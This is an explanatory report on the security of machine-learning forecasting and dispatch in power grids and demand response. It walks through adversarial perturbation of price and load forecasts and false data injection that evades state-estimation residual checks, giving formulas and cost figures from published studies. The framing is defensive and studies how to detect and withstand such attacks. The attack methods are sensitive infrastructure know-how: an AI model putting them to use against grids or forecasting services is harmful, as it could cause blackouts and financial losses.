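# Securing and Checking AI That Dispatches Power and Manages Electricity Demand

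## How electricity is dispatched and priced, and where AI enters

An electricity grid stores very little power, so its operator has to keep production equal to consumption at every moment. The operator does this through dispatch, which means deciding every few minutes how much each generator, battery or flexible load should produce or consume. Grid operators have long used optimisation software for this. Artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means machine learning (software that derives its rules from data), now forecasts some of the quantities on which dispatch depends. Companies outside the control room also use AI to decide when car chargers, batteries and factories draw power.

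A mistake in such a system, or an intruder who takes it over, can change how power flows. Securing the system means keeping intruders away from its data and commands, and checking it means producing evidence, before and during use, that its decisions stay within limits the grid can safely handle. How to do both depends on where in the dispatch process the AI's output takes effect.

### Balance and frequency

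All the generators in a large grid turn in step, and their common speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than generators feed in, the missing energy comes from the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When generators feed in too much, it rises. For this reason, the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, treats frequency as a basic indicator of the system's health.

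Several overlapping layers of control keep the grid's frequency near normal. In the first seconds after a power station fails, the inertia of the remaining machines slows the fall in frequency. Within about a minute, their governors, which work like a car's cruise control, raise output enough to stop the fall. The frequency is then stable but below normal, and secondary control restores it over the next one to ten minutes. Operators then put fresh capacity in place for the next failure, which can take hours. If the frequency falls too far, relays automatically disconnect customers.

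### From the day-ahead schedule to automatic control

Trading begins the day before delivery. Generators offer quantities and prices, and the market operator picks the cheapest combination that covers expected demand. The result is financially binding on buyers and sellers. *RTO in America*, an introduction by the US federal energy regulator (FERC) to the regional organisations that run grids and markets, reports that most transactions take place in this day-ahead market. They happen this early because large plants need long notice to start up and arrange fuel.

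On the day, the operator calculates again, because demand, weather and equipment never follow the schedule exactly. ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set in the Wholesale Energy Markets* explains that this happens every five minutes in New England. Software sorts the offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts as many as demand requires. Every accepted seller receives the same price, which is the offer of the resource that would supply the next increment of demand. A company that promises to cut consumption can compete with power stations. The full calculation, which engineers call optimal power flow, also accounts for the limits of power lines, so prices differ between places (New England has 900 pricing points). It also sets aside reserve, which is capacity kept ready for forecast errors and sudden losses.

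European markets follow a similar sequence. *System and Market Operations*, by Ela, Chen and Gillain, lists a day-ahead auction that closes at noon, further trading through the day, and shared platforms that grid operators use to correct the remaining imbalances. On 1 October 2025 the day-ahead auction moved from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks. Under hourly blocks, many generators changed output at the same moment, so the frequency swung predictably at the top of the hour without any fault or attack. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026) compares frequency records from before and after the reform and finds that these hourly swings shrank substantially. The comparison cannot exclude every seasonal influence, but a drop concentrated at hourly and half-hourly periods points strongly to the schedule change as the cause.

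Between two dispatch runs, automatic generation control corrects what is left over. The operator's computers collect measurements every two to six seconds and calculate one number, the area control error, for the part of the grid in their charge. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, NERC gives it as:

area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

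B is the area's agreed contribution to holding the frequency, expressed in megawatts per tenth of a hertz and negative by convention. Suppose an area with B at −50 has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is drawing 310 MW, while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first bracket gives −10 MW. The second term offsets 5 MW of that, since the grid as a whole has slightly too much power. The error is therefore −5 MW, and the software signals power stations to produce more. The European equivalent also needs no manual step. According to *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops*, a document about Europe's balancing platforms, the controller that monitors the frequency triggers the automatic reserve itself. Everything in the formula except B is a measurement or an entry in a schedule, so the accuracy of the control signal depends on the accuracy of those numbers.

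### Two generators and a wrong forecast

A grid with two generators shows why forecasts are valuable. Generator A can produce 100 MW and offers it at 30 euros per megawatt-hour, while generator B's power is offered at 80. When demand is 90 MW, A can cover all of it and would also supply the next unit of energy, so the price is 30 euros. When demand is 110 MW, A runs at its limit, B supplies the last 10 MW, and the price for all the power is 80 euros. The 22 per cent increase in demand raises the hourly bill from 2,700 to 8,800 euros.

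Suppose the day-ahead market expects 90 MW, sells that amount at 30 euros, and demand turns out to be 110 MW. Under the New England settlement rule, buyers keep their day-ahead price for what they bought and pay the real-time price for the rest. If B is warm and ready, the extra 20 MW cost them 1,600 euros for the hour, instead of the 600 they would have paid at 30 euros. But B's owner had no reason to start it, and if B is cold, A delivers only 100 MW, leaving supply 10 MW short. The frequency then falls until reserve fills the gap or relays cut customers off.

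Overestimating demand strains the grid less than underestimating it, since generators can turn down, but it costs buyers more. If the market expects 110 MW, buyers pay 8,800 euros in advance. If demand is then only 90 MW and the real-time price drops to 30 euros per MWh, they get back 600 euros for the 20 MW they did not need. They have paid 8,200 euros for an hour that would have cost 2,700 with a correct forecast. Most of the difference goes to A, and B earns 500 euros without producing anything. Somebody can therefore profit from a wrong forecast, and so has a motive to cause one.

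The example also shows why flexible demand has value. If a factory cuts its use by 15 MW for an hour, demand falls from 110 MW to 95 MW, B is no longer needed, and the price returns to 30. This is demand response, which means changing electricity use in response to a price or an instruction. An aggregator is a company that controls many small loads or batteries and offers them to the grid as one resource.

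### What AI does in the chain today

Grid operators have been cautious about AI. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the international association of power-system engineers, draws on a survey that closed in early 2023 and had 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. The working group chose five uses to study: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would survive a fault, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congested lines. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI to manage and plan assets, but only 23 per cent reported using it for daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred it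 in an advisory role.

AI can be given very different degrees of authority, and for security the degree matters more than the type of model. An AI may give advice that a person accepts or ignores. It may compute a schedule or bid that goes into the market software without anyone checking each number. Or it may control equipment directly, so that its output changes the power of a charger or battery.

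The best-documented use of AI is advising staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools that the Texas grid operator uses to forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power its large flexible loads will draw. The forecasts cover two hours to a week ahead and are updated hourly, and staff read them in a web-based analysis tool. Most average the results of seven conventional machine-learning methods, and a neural network adds a further forecast for some extreme weather. For control rooms, the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, offers an assistant called aLLarMa, which sorts alarms by urgency and answers operators' questions in plain English (EPRI, 2026). At a power engineering conference in Montreal in 2026, a panel from the software vendor OATI, the Californian grid operator and two research institutes discussed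 field experience with such language-model tools. OATI's own write-up, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, suggests interest in the tools but is weak evidence of how much any operator relies on them.

Once dispatch software uses a forecast as an input, the forecast affects dispatch directly instead of only advising operators. ERCOT has found that most anomalies in its market prices came from wrong inputs to its real-time dispatch calculation, and that its rule-based checks could leave some anomalies undetected for more than six months. The wrong inputs were ordinary data errors, and nothing in ERCOT's account suggests sabotage. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning system to find price anomalies sooner. It still considers using a learned model to speed up the optimal power flow calculation itself only a potential use.

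Battery bidding also belongs with the computed schedules. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so its owner needs a price forecast and a rule for turning it into bids. ERCOT lists battery operation and bidding strategy among possible uses of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It is hard to tell from market offers how many bidders already use it, because an offer contains only a quantity and a price. ERCOT would like to use machine learning to predict how batteries will charge and discharge, which suggests that it mainly observes what batteries do rather than how their owners make decisions.

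Aggregators now use software to control devices directly. CSIS describes virtual power plants, which use one piece of software to coordinate rooftop solar panels, electric cars, thermostats and industrial loads, and argues that only recent AI makes it possible to do this for thousands or millions of devices in real time. It cites a US Department of Energy projection that these plants could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030. The software has to act alone because nobody can approve a separate instruction for each car.

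So grid operators' caution about AI restrains only some of the companies that use it. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, concluded from its own trials that the potential of AI "will not be fully realized overnight", and ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to models that its engineers cannot interpret. Neither judgement binds a company that manages car chargers. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, observes that smaller utilities usually buy products with AI already inside and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. Many of these utilities have also moved to cloud services quickly, because regulators watch them less closely than large ones. High-consequence actions need far more safeguards than a customer's energy report does, and for these actions the paper recommends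 conditions for manual operation and a fallback, which is a simpler, trusted control method that takes over from the AI.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Industrial engineers distinguish information technology, which handles a company's records, messages and accounts, from operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. They also distinguish functional safety from security. Functional safety protects people and property from equipment that behaves wrongly, whatever the cause. Security protects data and systems from people who would read, alter or disable them. A programming error that overheats a transformer is a safety failure even if nobody has breached security. Stealing charging records breaches security without making any equipment unsafe, and an intruder who switches loads on and off causes both kinds of failure.

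The Purdue model, the usual way to describe an industrial network, arranges systems into levels by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI |
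|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, switches and other field devices | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
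| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models, AI agents, analysis of exported data |

As a rule of thumb for defence, the model's lower levels should be harder to reach from outside because an error there can do more damage. An aggregator's cloud platform breaks this rule. It runs on rented servers alongside billing and customer accounts, which would place it at level 4 or 5 by location. But it sends commands over the internet that open and close charger circuits at level 0, bypassing every level in between.

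Whether a system counts as OT depends on its effect. CISA uses the definition from the US standards institute NIST, which includes systems that "manage devices that interact with the physical environment", and a charging platform does this. An aggregator could object that it only publishes prices and that its customers decide for themselves. This objection is partly valid, because the definition also refers to a direct change in the physical world, and a driver who reads a tariff must still go to the garage and act on it. The objection no longer applies once the charger responds to the message automatically. Most commercial demand response aims for automatic response because a grid operator will pay more for a reduction it can count on.

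Classification matters in practice because business software can tolerate a Friday-afternoon update, a shared password or an hour's outage that a substation controller cannot. ERCOT notes that data previously not considered sensitive may need stronger security and backup once an application uses it for critical operational decisions. This can apply to a weather feed or a price forecast even if the data itself hasn't changed.

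### One aggregator, two lenses

Suppose a company manages 200,000 home chargers of 7 kW each, and one algorithm decides when each of them runs. On an ordinary evening, 50,000 of them are charging, for a total load of 350 MW. If all 200,000 were switched on at once, the load would be 1,400 MW. This is an upper bound, because it requires every charger to be plugged into a car whose battery isn't full.

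The algorithm looks good through the business lens, which covers cost, revenue and service to customers. At the prices in the two-generator example, shifting one hour of charging at 350 MW from a price of 80 euros per MWh to a price of 30 saves 17,500 euros, or 35 cents per car. This assumes a market large enough that the chargers do not affect the price. A manager would watch the savings, the number of cars full by morning and the complaints. A forecast that is slightly wrong on most days costs a little money, which a better forecast recovers the next month.

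For security, the largest change in power the platform can cause, how fast it can cause it, and who or what could trigger it matter far more than the average saving. Stopping all 50,000 active chargers removes 350 MW of demand and raises the grid frequency. Starting the 150,000 idle ones adds up to 1,050 MW and lowers it. Drivers normally plug in and unplug at different times, so total demand changes smoothly. A single algorithm can make the chargers act at the same time because of a stolen password, a faulty update or simply a price forecast that gives every car the same low-price minute. If the chargers respond within seconds, the change is over before the next five-minute dispatch run begins, and inertia, governors and reserve have to absorb it.

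## Manipulated price forecasts and a factory's demand response

A factory can profit from demand response without hearing from the grid operator. Its managers forecast tomorrow's prices, plan to produce more in the cheap hours and less in the expensive ones, and store the surplus product. Someone who tampers with the forecast's input data could make the factory buy power at the wrong time without breaking into its computers. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) calculated how much money a factory would lose this way.

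### From price forecast to production schedule

The forecast comes from a small neural network with about 374,000 parameters. It predicts all 24 hourly prices of the next day at once, using the previous day's prices and day-ahead forecasts of Germany's electricity demand, solar output, and onshore and offshore wind output. Kortmann and Cramer trained it on German data from 2023 and 2024, when the market still traded in hourly blocks, and held out November 2024 for testing.

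An optimiser then schedules the factory's power use for each hour. The main test uses an imaginary factory that needs 1 MW on average, can drop to half that, and can store three hours' worth of product. It must make the same total amount every day. Its flexibility depends on how much capacity it has beyond what steady production requires, which the tests vary from 5 to 50 per cent. The optimiser finds the cheapest schedule at the forecast prices, but the factory pays the actual prices.

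Without any attack, demand response cut the electricity bill by 3.2 per cent for the factory with 5 per cent spare capacity and by 8.3 per cent for the one with 50 per cent, compared with running at constant power all month.

### How a small change in the inputs misleads the model

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to a model's input that causes a large or harmful change in its output. Random errors of the same size usually have little effect because some raise the forecast while others lower it, but an attacker can choose errors that all move it in the same direction.

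To find the right direction for each input, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how much the forecast error would grow if each input rose slightly. Anyone who has the model can calculate it. The attacker raises the inputs that have a positive gradient, lowers those that have a negative one, and repeats this several times. One step looks like this:

new input = clip(old input + α × sign of the gradient)

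Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each input within ε of its true value. Kortmann and Cramer call ε the attack rate. A rate of 1 allows a change of about one standard deviation, a typical distance of the input from its average, and a rate of 0.1 allows about a tenth of that.

In experiments with wind forecasts, the direction of small changes to the input strongly affected the error. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, attacked a network that predicts Germany's wind power from weather maps, changing the wind speeds by no more than about half a metre per second. Random changes of that size left the typical error at 5.2 per cent of installed capacity, while changes chosen with the gradient raised it to 46 per cent.

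Kortmann and Cramer gave their attacker two goals. The untargeted attack pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original values, in either direction. The mirror attack pushes it towards a specific false price curve, made by flipping the original curve around the day's average price and stretching it threefold, so that cheap hours appear expensive and vice versa.

Either attack works only as long as nobody notices it. Kortmann and Cramer plotted the altered inputs for one day, 29 November 2024, and judged from the graphs that a person could easily spot changes above an attack rate of 0.1. Their main conclusion depends heavily on this limit, but they did not test it on factory staff or detection software.

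### What the attacks cost

At an attack rate of 0.1, the factory kept about 90 per cent of its savings. The most flexible version of the factory saved roughly 7.5 per cent of its bill instead of 8.3 per cent, a difference that would be hard to notice in monthly accounts.

Stronger mirror attacks did more damage. At a rate of 0.5, they eliminated the whole advantage of the most flexible factories. Above 0.35, the factories with the most spare capacity had the highest bills, because their schedules followed the false prices most closely. But changes this large leave obvious jumps in the wind data.

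The imaginary factory may not be typical, so Kortmann and Cramer repeated the test with simplified models of four kinds of electrolysis, which uses electric current to produce or purify a material. The amounts are in euros for November 2024.

| Process | Normal power | Bill at constant power | Saving without attack | Lost to mirror attack, rate 0.1 | Lost to mirror attack, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
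| Copper | 15 MW | 1,233,000 | 81,000 (6.6%) | 2,900 | 60,400 |
| Chlorine | 2.3 MW | 193,000 | 9,000 (4.7%) | 600 | 8,000 |
| Aluminium | 90 MW | 7,412,000 | 305,000 (4.1%) | 16,800 | 401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | 100 MW | 8,235,000 | 896,000 (10.9%) | 40,900 | 785,500 |

At a rate of 0.1, all four plants kept more than 90 per cent of their savings. The loss in euros depends mostly on the plant's size. The hydrogen plant lost almost 70 times as much as the chlorine plant, although it lost a smaller share of its savings. Only the aluminium plant ended up worse off than if it had never adjusted its production to prices. At a rate of 0.5, the attack cost it 96,500 euros more than demand response had saved.

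Unlike the others, the hydrogen plant can shut down completely for some hours. This makes its scheduling problem mathematically harder but did not make the plant noticeably more vulnerable.

### Why the larger forecast error did less harm

By the usual measures of error, the untargeted attack distorted the price forecast two to three times as much as the mirror attack, but it cost the factory much less. Even at a rate of 0.5, the imaginary factory kept more than 70 per cent of its savings under the untargeted attack.

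For example, suppose a factory needs 1 MWh in one of two hours, and power costs 20 euros per MWh in the first hour and 60 in the second. With a correct forecast, the factory buys in the first hour. If an attack adds 30 euros to both forecast prices, they become 50 and 90. Both are wrong, but the first hour is still forecast to be cheaper, so the factory buys then and pays 20 euros. If an attack instead swaps the two forecast prices, the factory buys in the second hour and pays 60 euros.

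The size of the error cannot explain this difference. The swap gets each price wrong by 40 euros. Adding 100 euros to both forecast prices would be a larger error but would still cost the factory nothing.

The same reasoning applies over 24 hours if the factory must use a fixed amount of energy per day. Adding 30 euros to every hour's price raises the cost of every possible schedule by the same amount, so the cheapest one stays the cheapest. The untargeted attack tended to move the whole price curve up or down, while the mirror attack left the daily average almost unchanged and altered which hours looked cheap. Even then, a small distortion often has no effect, because the optimiser changes its schedule only when the forecast prices make another one cheaper.

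Batteries behave similarly. Mukherjee and Panda (2026) proved in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* that if a battery ends the day with the charge it started with, an error in the average price matters only because the battery loses some energy when it charges and discharges. An error in the shape of the daily price curve costs money directly.

They also show that a forecast can become more accurate while the decision gets worse. Suppose a battery can buy at 5 and sell at 10, and each trade costs 4, so it can earn 1. The forecast is 7 and 14. Both prices are too high, but the gap of 7 is larger than the cost of trading, so the battery trades and earns 1. Now suppose the market has a legal price cap of 10, and the operator lowers the second forecast to 10 because a price of 14 is impossible. The mean squared error falls from 10 to 2, but the forecast gap is now only 3, so the battery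 stays idle and earns nothing.

Market data also show that more accurate price forecasts do not always bring more profit. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports no apparent correlation between improvements in statistical accuracy and in trading results for prices on the European exchange EPEX. The connection was more visible in the Iberian and New England markets, but even there only the most accurate methods earned more than the benchmark.

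Anyone testing such a system should therefore measure the harm to the decision. This means giving the manipulated forecast to the real optimiser, pricing the resulting schedule at actual prices, and working out how much of the saving remains:

share of saving kept = (bill at constant power − bill under attack) ÷ (bill at constant power − bill without attack)

A tester who looked only at forecast error would rank the two attacks in the wrong order and might spend the security budget on the less harmful one. Buyers may have to ask explicitly for a test of the forecasts' economic effect. According to *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), forecasters had not developed a standard procedure for evaluating it.

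### How far the 90 per cent figure reaches

The attacker in these tests knows every parameter of the forecasting model. This knowledge is difficult to get, so a real attacker would probably do less damage with the same change to the data. However, the mirror attack is a simple rule that isn't tailored to the particular factory. Kortmann and Cramer expect that a better-designed attack could cause larger losses, so 90 per cent is not a guaranteed minimum.

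The main results also come from a single month, November. Kortmann and Cramer retrained the forecasting model for each month of 2024 and repeated the mirror attack on the most flexible factory. In winter, an attack rate of 0.5 removed roughly all of the savings. In summer, the factory still saved money at that rate because solar power shapes the daily price curve too strongly for the attack to reverse it. So November was a fairly hard test, but the main results cover only the German day-ahead market and don't show what would happen in intraday trading.

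The calculation covers only the factory's electricity bill, not effects on the grid, where many loads reacting to the same false price could do far more harm than one factory.

Cramer (2024) had already shown in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* that an attacker does not need access to the model's internals. His simulated attacker sees only a battery company's input data and resulting trades. The attacker uses these to train a substitute model that imitates the company's decisions, then uses the substitute's gradient to choose changes to the data. With 2019 prices, the profits of a battery that relied on neural networks fell quickly and turned into losses.

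This result seems worse than the factory's, even though the attacker knew less, but the two tests used different criteria. Cramer did not limit the changes to a size that would go unnoticed. A battery also earns all its trading income from price differences, while a factory only saves a few per cent on a bill it has to pay anyway. Cramer's *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, an older comparison of a battery with a chlorine plant, likewise reports considerable losses, particularly for the battery. The factory's 90 per cent is therefore not a reliable guide for a battery owner.

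The attacker might also be a competitor. Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo (2025), in *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets*, consider companies that secretly alter the input data of other companies in the same market. Such an attacker would have a commercial motive and already understand how the victim trades.

### Defences and their cost in accuracy

Simple checks on incoming data already restrict an attacker. Before running the optimiser, Kortmann and Cramer removed altered values that were physically impossible, such as solar production at night or negative wind output, because these would have revealed the attack. In some cases, removing negative solar values eliminated a large part of the untargeted attack. For a factory, catching large changes matters most because small ones cost it little. Kortmann and Cramer consider automatic anomaly detection promising, especially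 against large changes, but did not test it.

A check should raise an alarm instead of silently correcting the numbers, because a correction can remove information the optimiser needs, as the price-cap example shows. The factory can then easily fall back on producing at constant power for a day. On the November figures, this would mean forgoing savings worth between 3 and 11 per cent of an average day's electricity bill.

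Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to mislead. The developer repeatedly alters input data to mislead the current version of the model, then trains it to give the right answer for the altered data. When Heinrich and colleagues did this with their national wind forecast, the error under attack fell from 46.18 to 7.77 per cent of installed capacity, but the error without an attack rose by almost a fifth, from 5.24 to 6.22 per cent.

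Some models need this protection much less. Heinrich and colleagues also tested an LSTM, a network that processes data as a sequence, on forecasts for single wind farms. The attack raised its error only from 12.90 to 15.30 per cent, and adversarial training lowered that only slightly, to 14.99 per cent. The LSTM may be less vulnerable partly because an attacker has less data to alter. It receives a single series of wind speeds for the farm, while each weather map for the national forecast contains 8,500 wind speeds.

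The loss of accuracy can also be much smaller. For forecasts of electricity demand, *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) reports that adversarial training more than halved the error on attacked data and added only 1 per cent to the error on clean data. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, described adversarial training as a balance between resisting attacks and staying accurate without them. A developer has to measure that balance for each model.

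Choosing a simpler model involves a similar trade-off. Cramer's battery test included a forecast from LASSO, a linear method that keeps the influence of each input small. Profits from using this forecast fell much more slowly under attack than profits from using the neural networks, but they were also significantly lower when there was no attack.

These wind and demand studies report how adversarial training changes the forecast error, but not how much of a factory's savings it would protect. A rough calculation suggests that the training might not be worth the cost. Suppose the loss of accuracy costs the factory 2 per cent of its savings every day, and the training prevents the whole 10 per cent loss on days with an attack. The factory then gains only if attacks occur on more than one day in five. An attack can turn a battery's profit into a loss, so the same training could pay off for a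 battery owner even if attacks were much rarer.

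## Manipulated measurements and load forecasts in the control room

A grid operator that works from false numbers can overload a power line or begin the day with too few generators running. The operator's software needs measurements of the grid's current state and forecasts of customer demand. Staff can check measurements against each other, but they can check a forecast only against other forecasts until the demand arrives.

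### How a control room checks its meters

Meters across the grid report power flows to the control centre, and all of them are slightly wrong. State estimation means calculating the grid's voltages and flows from these many imperfect measurements. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the common linear version:

z = Hx + e

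Here z is the list of meter readings and e is the list of their errors. The unknowns in x are the voltage angles at each point of the grid, whose differences drive power along the lines. The matrix H comes from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. It converts any set of angles into the readings that perfect meters would give. Because there are more meters than unknowns, usually no x fits every reading exactly, and the software picks the best fit:

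x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives accurate meters more weight. Multiplying x̂ by H gives the expected reading for each meter. Subtracting these from the actual readings gives the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm for bad data.

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same flow of 40 MW, and an alarm sounds when the length of the residual exceeds 2 MW. If an attacker raises one reading to 45 MW, the best estimate is 42.5 MW. Each reading is then 2.5 MW from the estimate, so the residual has a length of about 3.5 MW and the alarm sounds. If the attacker raises both readings to 45 MW, the estimate is 45 MW and the residual is zero, so the operator gets no warning that the estimate is 5 MW too high.

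Liu and colleagues proved that this works on a grid of any size if the attacker's changes to the readings, a, have the form a = Hc, where c is the error that the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. Engineers call such an attack false data injection, which means altering measurements so that a control system works from a wrong picture of the grid. In the example, H is a column of two ones and c is 5, so both readings must rise by 5.

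The attacker needs relatively few meters because each voltage angle affects only the readings nearby. On a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, changing the readings of 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into the estimate of one angle.

### Access, knowledge and protected meters

To use this result, an attacker must know H, which depends on the grid's layout. That layout changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also alter several readings together, either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or on their way to the estimation software. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both requirements are hard to meet. They add that experienced operators may notice a problem, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the effect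 of an attack calculated from it.

Protecting some of the meters removes the blind spot. Suppose the line in the example has a third meter that the attacker cannot reach. The readings are now 45, 45 and 40, the best estimate is 43.3 MW, and the residual has a length of about 4.1, so the alarm sounds. On a larger grid, a hidden attack has to leave every protected reading unchanged. No such attack exists if the protected meters alone are enough to calculate all the angles. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, or roughly 300 well-placed meters out of 1,122 on the 300-node grid.

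An alarm still doesn't show which meter is wrong. A traditional method removes the reading with the largest residual and recalculates the estimate. In the three-meter example, this would remove the accurate meter, which is 3.3 MW from the estimate, while the false ones are 1.7 MW away. The two false readings would then match exactly. The operator therefore has to record which meters are protected and investigate any disagreement with them instead of letting the software discard their readings.

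Independent measurements help in the same way. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, can provide a second reading where the grid previously had only one. They give little protection if their data pass through the same compromised computer as the other measurements.

Two developments have made this 2011 analysis more urgent. The first is that attackers may need less knowledge of the grid, though they still have to get false values into the data. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) addresses "blind" attacks, which do not require the grid's parameters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on machine-learning software that requires no detailed knowledge of the software in *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids*. The second is the use of neural networks for state estimation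 itself. They are fast enough for real-time use, but Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* that their results can be statistically accurate and still violate the physics of the grid. An operator who replaces the traditional calculation with a neural network therefore needs a separate physical check.

### A correct total in the wrong places

Dispatch software can also make a dangerous decision when its data show the correct total demand but put some of it in the wrong place. Suppose a town draws 60 MW. A line that can safely carry 50 MW supplies most of it, and an expensive local generator must supply the rest. False data show only 50 MW of demand in the town and an extra 10 MW somewhere else. The software plans to send 50 MW over the line and leaves the local generator off, so the line actually carries 60 MW.

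The attack in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) works on this principle. It alters reported demand and solar output by amounts that sum to zero and are chosen to overload vulnerable lines. Extra reserve does not prevent the overload, because the grid as a whole has enough power. The line's own flow meter would reveal the overload unless the attacker had changed that reading too, so protected meters matter for dispatch as well as monitoring.

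### A forecast that is 15 MW too low

In the two-generator example, generator A can supply 100 MW, and B can help only if somebody has warmed it up. Suppose demand will be 110 MW but a manipulated forecast puts it at 95. The operator schedules A alone. A has 5 MW to spare, so when demand reaches 110, supply is 10 MW short:

shortage = error in the forecast − capacity ready to respond = 15 − 5 = 10 MW

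Requiring reserve equal to 3 per cent of forecast demand would not help, because that is only 2.85 MW, which A already has. If the rule requires 15 MW, the operator must also keep B warm with at least 10 MW available. The forecast is just as wrong, but B fills the gap and nobody loses power. The operator must pay B to stand by every day, including days without an attack.

Reserve also has to cover generator failures. While B is supplying the missing 10 MW, that capacity cannot replace a failed generator, so even an attack that causes no blackout leaves the grid with less spare reserve for a while. If the reserve requirement is a percentage of forecast demand, a forecast that is too low reduces the required reserve as well as the scheduled generation. A fixed requirement, such as the output of the largest generator, avoids this.

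Buyers could even profit from the low forecast. Under the settlement rule in the example, they pay 2,850 euros in advance for 95 MW and 1,200 euros for the remaining 15 MW. The total is 4,050 euros, compared with 8,800 euros under a correct forecast. The cost of keeping B warm would offset some of that saving.

### How a few degrees led to load shedding

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, simulated how manipulated forecasts would affect a day of grid operation. They believed theirs was the first study of the security of load forecasting in power system operations. They trained three kinds of neural network on Swiss electricity demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. A scheduling program used the forecasts to decide a day ahead which of seven generators to start. A second program then tried to meet the actual demand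 with the generators that were running. Demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, total capacity was 11,900 MW, and reserve was 3 per cent of the forecast.

The attacker could change only the temperature forecasts, which operators often buy from outside weather services, and by no more than 4°F (2.2°C). The attacker did not know the model's parameters. One version of the attack trained a substitute model on historical data, and the other estimated the gradient by sending slightly different inputs to the forecasting service and comparing the forecasts it returned.

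The attacks raised the average forecast error from 1.5–1.7 per cent to 9–13 per cent, well above the 3 per cent reserve. In a ten-week simulation with forecasts pushed downwards, the operator had to disconnect customers (load shedding) on 19 or 22 of the 70 days, depending on the version of the attack. On 60 or more days, the running generators could not change output fast enough to follow demand. The table has no equivalent count for correct forecasts, so it is unclear how many of these ramping problems the attack caused.

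Pushing the forecasts up only wasted money. Small temperature changes mostly added start-up costs, while larger ones sometimes led to a completely different schedule. On some days the added cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

The load-shedding figures are probably too high for a real control room. The simulated operator decides once, a day ahead, and cannot import power or start a fast generator when demand runs above the forecast. The second version of the attack also requires access to the forecasting service. But the simulation does not limit how much power the lines can carry, and Chen and colleagues expected more constraints to make the damage worse.

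A temperature change of only 1°F (about half a degree Celsius) moved some of the forecasts by more than 500 MW, at least 5 per cent of demand. Real customers are very unlikely to react that strongly to such a small change, so a simpler model that links demand to temperature could expose many of the false forecasts.

Checking today's weather data does not help if the attacker has already altered the demand records used for training. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates records that are too high, which lead to overestimates and economic losses, and records that are too low, which create a risk of blackouts. It tests a form of regression designed to cope with outliers as a defence.

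### When a 22 kW error was too much

After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages, and each stage depends on a forecast of how much power the reconnected buildings will draw. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated an attack on these forecasts in a modified version of a standard 123-node local network. The network restarts as four microgrids, small grids that run on their own. The attack changes a few weather values in the 72 hours of data used for each forecast. A planning program schedules the restoration from the false forecasts, and a second program checks whether the plan would work with the actual loads.

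| Microgrid | Altered weather values needed for failure | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

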